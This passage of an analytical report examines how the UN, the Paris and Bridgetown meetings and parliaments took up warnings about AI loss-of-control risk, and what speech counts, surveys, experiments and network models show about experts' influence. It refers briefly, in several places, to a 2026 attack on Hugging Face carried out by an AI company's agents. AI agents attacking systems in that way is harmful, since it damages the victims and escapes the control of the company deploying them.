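The United States, China, Britain and France, four of the five permanent members of the Security Council, did not sign. Nearly all the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China. Britain and France were not opposed to the idea. Andy Burnham proposed his own route through the G20 that same week, and Emmanuel Macron was to host a meeting in November, so each may have preferred an initiative he could lead.

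On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. The Hugging Face incident and the autumn's warnings had evidently not changed his government's position. A year earlier, a US official had told the Security Council that the government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

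The next day France, which held the Council's presidency, convened a session with Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers therefore included representatives of the victim of the attack, the company whose agents had carried it out and a competitor that had reported similar cases.

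Bengio criticised the executives. He said companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks, yet offered no convincing technical solutions and claimed to be trapped in a race. In the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the race a product of the companies' own choices: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He did not explain how a company that slowed down alone would stop its rivals from overtaking it, and he told the Council not to count on companies to slow down.

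He demanded that developers have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy, and that they report all security incidents. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and to require developers to carry liability insurance. He listed concentrated power as a global threat alongside misuse and loss of control, and insisted that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". That appeal was likely to interest governments with no AI industry. He did not mention extinction or superintelligence, both of which Yi Zeng had mentioned in 2023.

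Altman and Amodei also warned the Council about the risks, the Associated Press reported. The session was a briefing, like the one in 2023, and briefings do not normally end in a decision. If a member had proposed a binding resolution along Bengio's lines, the United States could have vetoed it.

Campaigners wanted more than the joint call. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. He cited Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, who had urged the same limits in the week before the Assembly. Türk's request went further than anything Guterres or the 22 leaders had asked for, though his office usually deals with existing abuses.

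### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November Macron convened about 50 people in Paris and by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury Secretary, Bengio, and executives from seven companies. The meeting took place outside the UN, though UN representatives attended. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Security.

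Companies as well as governments signed it. Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have a means of interrupting the models. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Both agreed to work on a common method for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and to put non-sensitive results in a public repository.

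Macron's office presented this as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response. That claim holds only on a narrow reading, because 16 companies had already made safety promises in Seoul in 2024. The public repository could be a real advance, because outsiders would see results that companies can now withhold. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the official announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The article also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

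Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Before the summit, his envoy for technology, Amandeep Gill, reported that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the Assembly's main week that year, compared with three in 2017. That count, reported in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, does not distinguish concern about jobs or deepfakes from concern about losing control of AI. Gill added that 32 states now supported the Finnish and Norwegian call.

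Guterres asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, it would contain shared safety measures, common testing methods, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put all this into practice. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* quotes him asking states to develop the framework within the next year. But when he spoke to reporters at the close, he asked only that states begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX. His term ends in December, and he promised to recommend the subject to his successor.

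Gill had already explained that countries would use the framework to build their own systems for assessing risk, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome for the summit. This made it easy for governments to attend. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were also expected.

Guterres again relied on the developers' authority for the most serious danger, much as he had in 2023. He argued that when they say the risks could be profound, the world "has a responsibility to take those warnings seriously" (Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). This time he also cited the Panel's finding that safeguards trail capabilities. His own main theme, though, was that AI is the biggest transfer of power in history, from states to a small number of companies and individuals.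 A government can share that complaint without having any opinion on superintelligence.

### Three kinds of objection

Trump's government is willing to discuss AI with other countries but objects to international authority over it. It sent representatives to Paris and agreed to send one to Bridgetown, but it opposed even the appointment of a panel that can only write reports. It fears that other countries would use international rules to restrain American companies, which are ahead in AI. Critics can reply that a danger that crosses borders is hard for one country to manage alone, but this will not persuade Trump, who regards the danger as a hoax.

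China's complaint is about who makes the rules. In 2023 Zhang Jun supported a central role for the UN and criticised "exclusive small clubs" of developed countries that obstruct other countries' technology, clearly referring to American limits on the sale of advanced chips. This helps explain why China did not join a call that two Western European leaders started, although that is an inference from its earlier position. China has been more willing to take part in work on development, and has nominated a centre for the UN's training network. But Zhang insisted that each country should govern AI according to its own national conditions. An institution that verifies what happens inside Chinese laboratories would test his support for the UN much more than a training network does.

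Poorer states mostly object to being excluded, and many want more international action. Mottley said in Barbados that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. Asked by an interviewer, she agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue in July had never taken part in international discussions on AI before.

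They also lack the means to respond to an incident. According to figures Gill cited, high-income countries have about 500 computer emergency response teams, while low-income countries have six. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the Scientific Panel, pointed out that models perform worse and may be less safe in many African and Caribbean languages, so a test in English can miss faults that a user in Barbados or Nigeria would encounter. These problems are reasons for safety work as much as for development, and they show that the two aims conflict less than they appeared to in the debates of 2023. Funding is harder to secure than agreement. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports 27 centres in the UN's training network, but the global fund that Guterres wants is still a proposal.

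Poorer states have enough votes to pass almost any resolution in the General Assembly, but they have no frontier AI laboratories. The United States and China, the two countries that do, can each veto a binding decision in the Security Council.

### What binds anyone

| Outcome | What it is | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council meetings, 2023 to 2026 | Briefings | None; the Council took no binding decision on AI safety |
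| Advisory body, 2023 to 2024 | Temporary expert body | None |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Declaration by UN members | None |
| Scientific Panel, 2025 | Permanent institution | Can publish findings, but cannot inspect or give orders |
| Global Dialogue, 2026 | Recurring meeting of governments | None |
| Joint call on frontier AI, 2026 | Declaration by a group of leaders | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Declaration by governments and companies | None |
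| Bridgetown framework | Request by the Secretary-General | None, and states have yet to write it |

Macron suggested a way around the deadlock in a video message to Bridgetown. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a country's market. Mottley also spoke of conditions of sale. Governments could impose such a condition through their own laws, without a treaty or American consent. The EU already does something similar with the AI Act. Barbados alone is too small a market to influence OpenAI or Google, but several dozen countries with the same condition might be large enough together.

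The UN has moved slowly towards binding rules even on autonomous weapons, a much narrower question. In July 2023 Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that kill without human control. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials at a New York forum were still asking states to begin negotiating one, and Guterres repeated his call for a ban in Bridgetown that November.

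## What speeches, surveys and experiments show about elite influence

Accounts of how a parliament took up an idea are mostly about the people who raised it there, so they tend to make those people look important. Members who heard the same experts and did nothing rarely appear. Researchers have also counted speeches across whole legislatures, polled elected officials and run experiments, which can identify members who ignored the warnings. Most of this work is about AI in general, and only a small part deals with existential risk.

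### What members say about AI

In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected transcripts of speeches given between 2014 and 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. They used language-processing software and their own reading to identify frames, meaning the side of an issue that a speaker presents as the important one. For example, one member may treat AI as a matter of defence and another as a matter of jobs.

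Members of all four legislatures talked far more about AI after the release of ChatGPT, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the increase. Otherwise, each legislature focused on its own priorities. Americans emphasised defence, Singaporeans connected AI with economic innovation and workforce training, and members of the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss members said little about AI, and mostly discussed regulation.

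If a few famous scientists had set the agenda, the four legislatures would probably have talked about AI in more similar ways. ChatGPT is a more likely reason they all started talking about it than any campaign, because members everywhere could try it without meeting an expert. But the comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the experts, because the period "after ChatGPT" also includes the pause letter, the extinction statement and most other expert efforts to raise the alarm. "Ethics and regulation" is also broad enough to cover both biased hiring software and machines that nobody can switch off.

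Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found much less change in the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024. CAIS, a German internet research centre unrelated to the Center for AI Safety, summarises their results in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The narratives about AI stayed much the same through the release of ChatGPT and the adoption of the AI Act. Members continued to present AI as something governments can steer and to call for coordinated regulation.

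The two findings are compatible, since politicians can say the same things more often. The second finding suggests a limit to what the scientists achieved in Brussels, because members remained confident that people can govern AI despite warnings that they might not be able to.

The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* covers two sets of British speeches. Ajda Pretnar Žagar, a computer scientist from Ljubljana, first collected 1,025 speeches that mentioned AI between 2015 and July 2022. Only four dated from 2015, but more than 250 dated from 2018, the year in which Lord Clement-Jones's committee reported and the government agreed a £1 billion deal for the AI industry. The main subjects in this first set were health care, data protection, Brexit and industry. She then collected 501 speeches from debates with AI in their titles, held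 between December 2022 and April 2024, and this time also found a group of speeches about risk.

A committee report and some public money were enough to produce the 2018 peak, so not every surge can be credited to a product or a celebrity. The later talk of risk coincides roughly with the Bletchley summit. Ministers had put the subject on the agenda by then, so members may have been following the government, whose advisers had listened to safety researchers. If so, the experts influenced Parliament indirectly, and anyone relying on a count of speeches would attribute the effect to the summit.

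Pretnar Žagar openly describes the many choices behind such results. Politicians in 2018 often used "AI" as a catchphrase in lists of exciting technologies, so she kept only the sentences containing the term, but then could not tell what many of them were about. She set the number of groups at four because the text did not separate neatly. She also selected the earlier speeches by any mention of AI and the later ones by debate title. Selecting by title leaves out passing mentions, which may partly explain why risk stands out more in the later speeches.

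Any keyword count has similar problems. It misses a member who talks about "machines we can't switch off" without saying AI, and it counts a member who mocks the idea of extinction the same as one who fears it. A search for existential risk would also pick up a remark by Altman that Senator Blumenthal took to be about jobs.

Researchers must also translate the speeches or use software that handles several languages, because Members of the European Parliament speak in 24 official languages and Swiss members mostly in German, French or Italian. The French version of the AI Act uses *contrôle humain* where the English has "human oversight". If software translates the phrase literally as "human control", a routine speech about supervising a hiring tool can be mistaken for one about loss of control.

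### Who speaks first outside parliament

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) asked whether academics were leading the Swedish debate on AI while politicians stayed fairly quiet. They searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, found 318 articles that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were actually about it. Three native speakers, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the articles and judged whether each author's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential) or no risk.

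Academics wrote 31 of the Swedish opinion articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and campaign groups or other non-profits 10. Academics and companies wrote the remaining four together. Only 11 articles were about long-term risk, and no politician, non-profit or academic computer scientist wrote any of them. Computer scientists mostly wrote about nearer problems. The academics who warned about long-term risk came mainly from mathematics, economics, philosophy and neuroscience, and one mathematician wrote four articles.

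This supports the claim that academics spoke first but is no evidence that politicians followed, since the study coded most of the politicians' articles as not discussing risk. The numbers are small. They are also slightly inconsistent, because the table that sorts articles by risk includes only 12 of the politicians' 14. Editors may also prefer a professor on a technical subject, and a politician who writes no opinion pieces can still speak in parliament or work on a law. One of the researchers had written two of the articles, including one headlined (in translation) "Scare talk about AI hides the real problems". She disclosed this and left both for her colleagues to classify.

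Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used statistical models of weekly activity to see whether a rise in one group's attention to AI went with a rise in another's.

When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a number varies, members of Congress posted about 22 per cent more than usual that week. When *New York Times* coverage rose by a comparable amount, they posted 13 per cent more. When members' own messages rose, the public's rose by only about 2 per cent. A second model, which looked at the effects of previous weeks, produced similar results, with the public accounting for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention.

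People who post with the hashtag #AI are hardly typical voters, and many are probably researchers, marketers or enthusiasts. Schiff did not count experts separately, so his "public" includes some of the people whose influence is in dispute. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for the influence of public opinion over that of elites. The effect was also small in absolute terms, at one or two extra messages a week from the whole of Congress. It appeared when people discussed AI in general or its economic benefits, but it was not statistically significant for ethical issues, the category closest to safety. Schiff warns that an outside event could have moved both groups, and his data stop three years before ChatGPT.

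Schiff's other work gives experts a larger role. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* found that early American AI policy paid minimal attention to events and indicators that highlighted social or ethical problems, and that experts dominated the proposed solutions. In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, he calls the emerging agenda "primarily expert-driven". These experts advised on many subjects, including competition with China, so their influence does not mean that people worried about superintelligence were in charge.

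### What officials answer when asked

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

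The researchers connect the change with ChatGPT, though they accept that they can't rule out other influences. The experts' warnings are an obvious alternative, because the second survey took place in May and June 2023, when Hinton had just left Google and the extinction statement was in the news. But officials were not simply repeating that statement. Across the two surveys, 83 per cent expected more surveillance, 69 per cent more misinformation and 59 per cent more political polarisation, none of which the statement mentioned.

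Just over half the officials said they felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 per cent felt adequately informed. In Haas's theory, officials turn to experts when they are uncertain, as these officials were. But most did not expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to seek advice. National legislators have more reason to seek it, but comparable surveys of them are hard to find.

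### Experiments with warnings

Critics such as Gebru argue that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the first half of 2024. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in content but not style.

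The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result just missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted it, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

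This is good evidence about individuals, but much of the critics' complaint is about institutions. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee has time for only a limited number of hearings each year. The participants also read a few headlines and answered questions straight away, without having to consider a party leader, a lobbyist or any consequences. A legislator has to consider all three and may hear a warning many times before acting, so we can infer little about the effect on a vote from the size of the effect on a reader.

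In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff ran a field experiment with an AI think tank, emailing more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly chose whether each office received a story about AI, expert information about it, or only background on the think tank, then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended an online seminar. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, but the difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better.

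One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed any AI law or if their legislature had more staff and resources. The result suggests that politicians do not want only technical expertise, and it helps explain why ControlAI brings press cuttings to its briefings. But clicking a link takes little effort, and none of the emails was about extinction. All of them also came from the same organisation, so the experiment could not test whether a famous sender would have drawn more clicks.

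*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a March 2026 Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning of extinction that Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median participant put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 70 per cent if AI development continued unimpeded, and 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

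The high figures mean little, because people who attend such an event are probably already interested and there was no comparison group. One of the researchers had also written the book under discussion. The contrast between newcomers and experts is more useful, though it too comes from a small sample. Most legislators are newcomers, so a briefing may well change their minds, but the survey does not show how long such a change lasts.

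None of these experiments tests whether the messenger matters, and any claim about elite influence depends on that. To find out whether a warning is more persuasive when it comes from Hinton, a researcher could show the same text to three groups of legislators, attributing it to Hinton for one group, an unknown campaigner for another and a company executive for the third. The closest design is in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts read a randomly assigned passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not discuss existential risk. But each author made a different argument, so a difference in readers' reactions could come from the argument rather than the name. AI experts are also less likely than legislators to rely on a famous name when judging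 a warning.

### Does talk of extinction mobilise anyone?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warning about existential risk doesn't mobilise the public. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they take existential risk seriously, so they are criticising their own side's tactics. They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

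A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked as the most compelling theme, children second and existential risk last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, the group most receptive to it, existential risk ranked fourth.

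An earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that AI ranked low among public concerns, behind war, climate change and unemployment. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until press reports in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots.

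The message test ranks messages only against one another, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. Participants also chose the messages they thought would move them to act, but they did not have to act. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Many people therefore share the worry but give it low priority. The fieldwork also took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

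ControlAI was winning the support of more than 100 British legislators with the same message the public was ignoring. Part of the explanation, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, is that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public does not care much about. A member of Parliament in a 45-minute meeting can ask questions and look through a list of Nobel laureates, whereas someone choosing between slogans on a screen has a few seconds and no reason to look further.

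They therefore underestimate how far a campaign can get in Parliament without public enthusiasm. Their argument better explains why the campaign then stalled, since ministers could refuse to introduce a law without fear of losing their seats.

### Telling elite influence from its rivals

Experts' warnings compete with at least four other explanations for what legislatures did. Each would leave a different pattern in the evidence.

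| If this was the main cause | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Expert warnings | members who had contact with the experts went further than similar members who did not |
| Product launches | talk of losing control rose soon after a release, before the best-known experts spoke |
| Incidents | concern jumped after an event, even among members whom nobody had briefed |
| Public opinion | polls moved before speeches, and members from the most worried districts acted first |
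| Lobbying | members' positions followed their meetings and donations, and amendments borrowed companies' wording |

Of the possible tests of elite influence, researchers have come closest to one based on timing. The studies of speeches and local officials compare the years before and after ChatGPT, but such long periods make it hard to separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. A more precise test would count phrases such as "loss of control" week by week between December 2022 and June 2023. ChatGPT was on the market for almost four months before the pause letter, so an early rise would suggest that the product drove concern, while a rise only in April or later would suggest that the experts did. The transcripts are public, so this would need few resources. It would work less well for 2026, because the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all fell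 within about eight weeks.

The evidence that speakers cite named experts is mostly individual cases, such as Guterres invoking the scientists in June 2023 or peers quoting Amodei and Hinton. A systematic count across a legislature would show whether many members cite experts or only an enthusiastic few do, and whether they cite LeCun as often as Hinton. To show influence, a researcher would also need to know what each member had said before encountering the expert.

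The strongest test compares exposed with unexposed members, and it can be done in a real legislature. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working for a group of legislators in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed each of about 75 legislators on four of them, chosen at random. Because the choice was random, earlier opinions could not explain a difference in support between briefed and unbriefed members. The centre presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

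Nobody appears to have done this with briefings on existential risk. The closest work on AI, Schiff and Schiff's email study, measured interest rather than support. ControlAI's conversion rates cover only members who agreed to a meeting. Committee hearings have a similar flaw, since members often ask to join committees on subjects that interest them.

Researchers have hardly tested the remaining explanations. Counts of companies' meetings with ministers and commissioners show who had access but not whose mind changed. On public opinion, CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that American state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their own states influence them most. That study is not about AI, but it suggests researchers should not expect to find a single cause.

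A campaign could run Zelizer's test with little extra work. Because it can't brief every member in the same month, it could choose at random whom to approach first. After six months, it could compare the speeches and votes of everyone in the early group, including those who refused a meeting, with those of everyone still waiting. It would have to do this when it starts work in a new parliament. It is probably too late in Westminster, because many members have already had the briefing and the others have read about it in the newspapers.

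## What network structure explains

A randomised trial of briefings would be complicated by the fact that members of parliament talk to each other. A briefed member may persuade a colleague who is still waiting for a briefing, and comparing the two groups would then understate the briefings' effect. Such conversations matter a great deal to how an idea spreads through a parliament, and whether they happen depends on who knows whom.

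### Twelve legislators in a ring

Suppose twelve legislators sit in a ring, numbered like the hours on a clock, and each listens to the two nearest colleagues on each side. Legislator 1 listens to 11, 12, 2 and 3. In each round, legislators who have not yet taken up the concern do so if enough of their four contacts already have. Centola and Macy used the same kind of ring to distinguish simple from complex contagion.

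Suppose each member needs two converted contacts before converting, and legislators 1 and 2 start as converts. Legislators 3 and 12 each listen to both, so they convert in the first round. In the second round, 4 converts after hearing from 2 and 3, and 11 converts after hearing from 12 and 1. The concern spreads around the ring in both directions, two members per round, and reaches 7 and 8 in the fifth. If 1 and 7 start instead, from opposite sides of the ring, eight of their colleagues know one convert each and the other two, 4 and 10, know none, so nobody else converts, however long the process runs.

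If one contact is enough to convert a colleague, the distant pair converts all ten colleagues in two rounds, eight in the first and two in the second. The adjacent pair needs three rounds because they share most of their contacts.

| Who starts | One contact is enough | Two contacts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
| 1 and 7 | 2 rounds | Nobody else converts |
| 1 and 2, with an extra link between 1 and 7 | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
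| 1 and 2, with extra links from both of them to 7 | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |

The last two rows show why the width of a bridge matters. One friendship across the ring saves a round if a single contact is enough, but not if members need two, because member 7 still has to wait for the second contact. Adding a second friendship that also ends at member 7 does save a round.

### The celebrity and the cross-party group

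When Hinton gives a television interview, every legislator can hear him, but he is still only one source. Centola and Macy stress the difference between the number of exposures and the number of sources. If each hearing converts a person with probability *P*, the chance of conversion after *E* hearings is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*E*</sup>. With a probability of 5 per cent, twenty hearings would convert about 64 per cent of listeners, so repetition works well for a simple contagion, where one source is enough. If people need two different sources, Hinton's twentieth interview adds nothing to his first. Centola says in Undark's *Five Questions for Damon Centola* that changing behaviour takes "more than awareness".

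A broadcast can still help concern spread in the model. If every legislator counts Hinton as one of the two confirmations, each needs only one colleague to provide the other, and the distant pair who had converted nobody now convert everyone in two rounds. On this account, a famous scientist has the most effect in a legislature that already has a few scattered converts, and little effect in one that has none.

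Something like this may have happened in Washington in September 2026. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a magazine interview with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares had arranged to meet one representative, but about six members came through the room, asking how much time they had. These members had also just read about the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so they may not have needed confirmation from colleagues. Zvi also reports that the book persuaded Greg Casar, who later co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, which suggests that some members need only one source.

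Centola and Macy give four reasons why people wait for confirmation: joining has fewer downsides once others have joined, a claim becomes more credible, the behaviour becomes more respectable, and emotion spreads in a crowd. A Nobel laureate can make a claim credible, but only other politicians can show a parliamentarian that talking about extinction will not make them look foolish. This may be why ControlAI shows parliamentarians the list of scientists and also publishes the names of its parliamentary supporters.

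The model suggests a drawback to cross-party groups, which are usually praised for their range. If a group has only one member from each party, each member goes back to colleagues who know no other convert, as legislators 1 and 7 do. A group with several members from each party would spread concern more effectively. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later review of the research, explains that strong ties tend to form wide bridges because friends share friends, although wide bridges can also cross long distances. ControlAI regularly asked each member which colleagues might be interested, which probably helped because it followed existing friendships. The 11 MPs behind the kill switch amendment covered a wide political range, but in the model their influence would depend on how many allies each had in their own party.

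The ring leaves out a great deal. Nobody in it argues against the concern or has second thoughts, and every member has the same threshold. It has no party whips or ministers, although in a real parliament one party leader can decide how hundreds of members vote. Small changes can also reverse the result. If legislator 2 converts on the word of legislator 1 alone, the distant pair, which had failed to spread the concern, reaches everyone four rounds later. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* bases its argument on exceptions of this kind.

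Campaigners have reached a similar view from experience. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the think tank's head cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that a single meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message from several independent people. His advice depends on those people being independent, which is harder to achieve than it looks.

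### The same people on many bodies

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists Russell, Bengio and Tegmark among its eight planners. Five people connected with the concern about advanced AI appear repeatedly in groups like this one.

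| Person | Places on expert bodies | Institutes and campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chairs the International AI Safety Report; co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel; chaired a drafting group for the EU code; joined the OECD's AI futures group and the British taskforce's advisory board | Signed both 2023 statements; founded the research laboratory LawZero in 2025 |
| Stuart Russell | Co-chaired the OECD's AI futures group; helped plan the Singapore meeting | Signed the pause letter; founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |
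| Geoffrey Hinton | Advised on the 2025 International AI Safety Report | Signed the extinction statement and the call to prohibit superintelligence; briefed members of Congress |
| Max Tegmark | Helped plan the Singapore meeting and coordinate its text | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute; opposed Anthropic's share sale |
| Jaan Tallinn | Sat on the UN's advisory body on AI | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; backs ControlAI |

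Bengio and Russell are brokers in the strict sense, because they carry ideas between scientists and officials who would otherwise seldom meet. Hinton is mainly a broadcaster with few official posts. Tallinn connects people through funding. His Survival and Flourishing Fund was the main funder of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which briefed Downing Street in 2023, and he invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. LawZero began with about $30 million from donors who included Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

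Song and colleagues also list contributors from the British AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, the OECD, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Campaigners and the officials they hope to persuade had worked on the same document, although it covered only technical research and not policy.

Bengio helped to lead the work on the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore agenda, the EU code and the UN Panel's brief, and the Singapore agenda explicitly builds on the International AI Safety Report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent warnings would be. Suppose a minister puts the chance that loss of control is a serious danger at 10 per cent, and thinks a warning would be three times as likely if the danger were serious as if it were not. Four independent warnings would raise that chance to 90 per cent. If all four documents repeat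 one judgement, it rises only to 25 per cent.

The truth lies between these two figures. Bengio's report had sceptics among its advisers, and governments from every region chose the UN Panel. Officials also have a limited number of eminent computer scientists to choose from, so we should expect them to keep choosing the same ones. Sceptics create the same difficulty, because LeCun and Ng appear on so many letters that a politician can easily mistake their views for those of the whole profession. The best correction is independent evidence, such as the British institute's own tests of what AI models can do to computer networks.

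Co-authorship of research papers shows a similar reliance on a few people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics researchers. Leaving out the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one field from 83 to almost 90 per cent. However, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the division is less complete than the collaboration figures suggest. Still, if a handful of people stopped working across the two fields, legislators would have fewer advisers who could explain both kinds of risk.

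### Research grants and fellowships

Most of the organisations that raised the concern with governments depend on a few rich donors. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up one of the largest donors, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. By September 2023 it had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1 million for David Krueger's work. Krueger had just joined the British taskforce, and three of the four organisations it had recently named as partners had received money from donors associated with effective altruism.

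The Future of Life Institute received the biggest single gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens that it sold for about $665 million, compared with Musk's $10 million in 2015. Buterin's gift came six years after the institute's first open letter, so it cannot explain that letter.

Fellowships are a more direct route into government. Open Philanthropy supported 15 people in the first class of its Technology Policy Fellowship. They went to work on AI or biosecurity in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funds, then took on this kind of work. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, an account the Daily Caller News Foundation repeats. Horizon was still recruiting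 in summer 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

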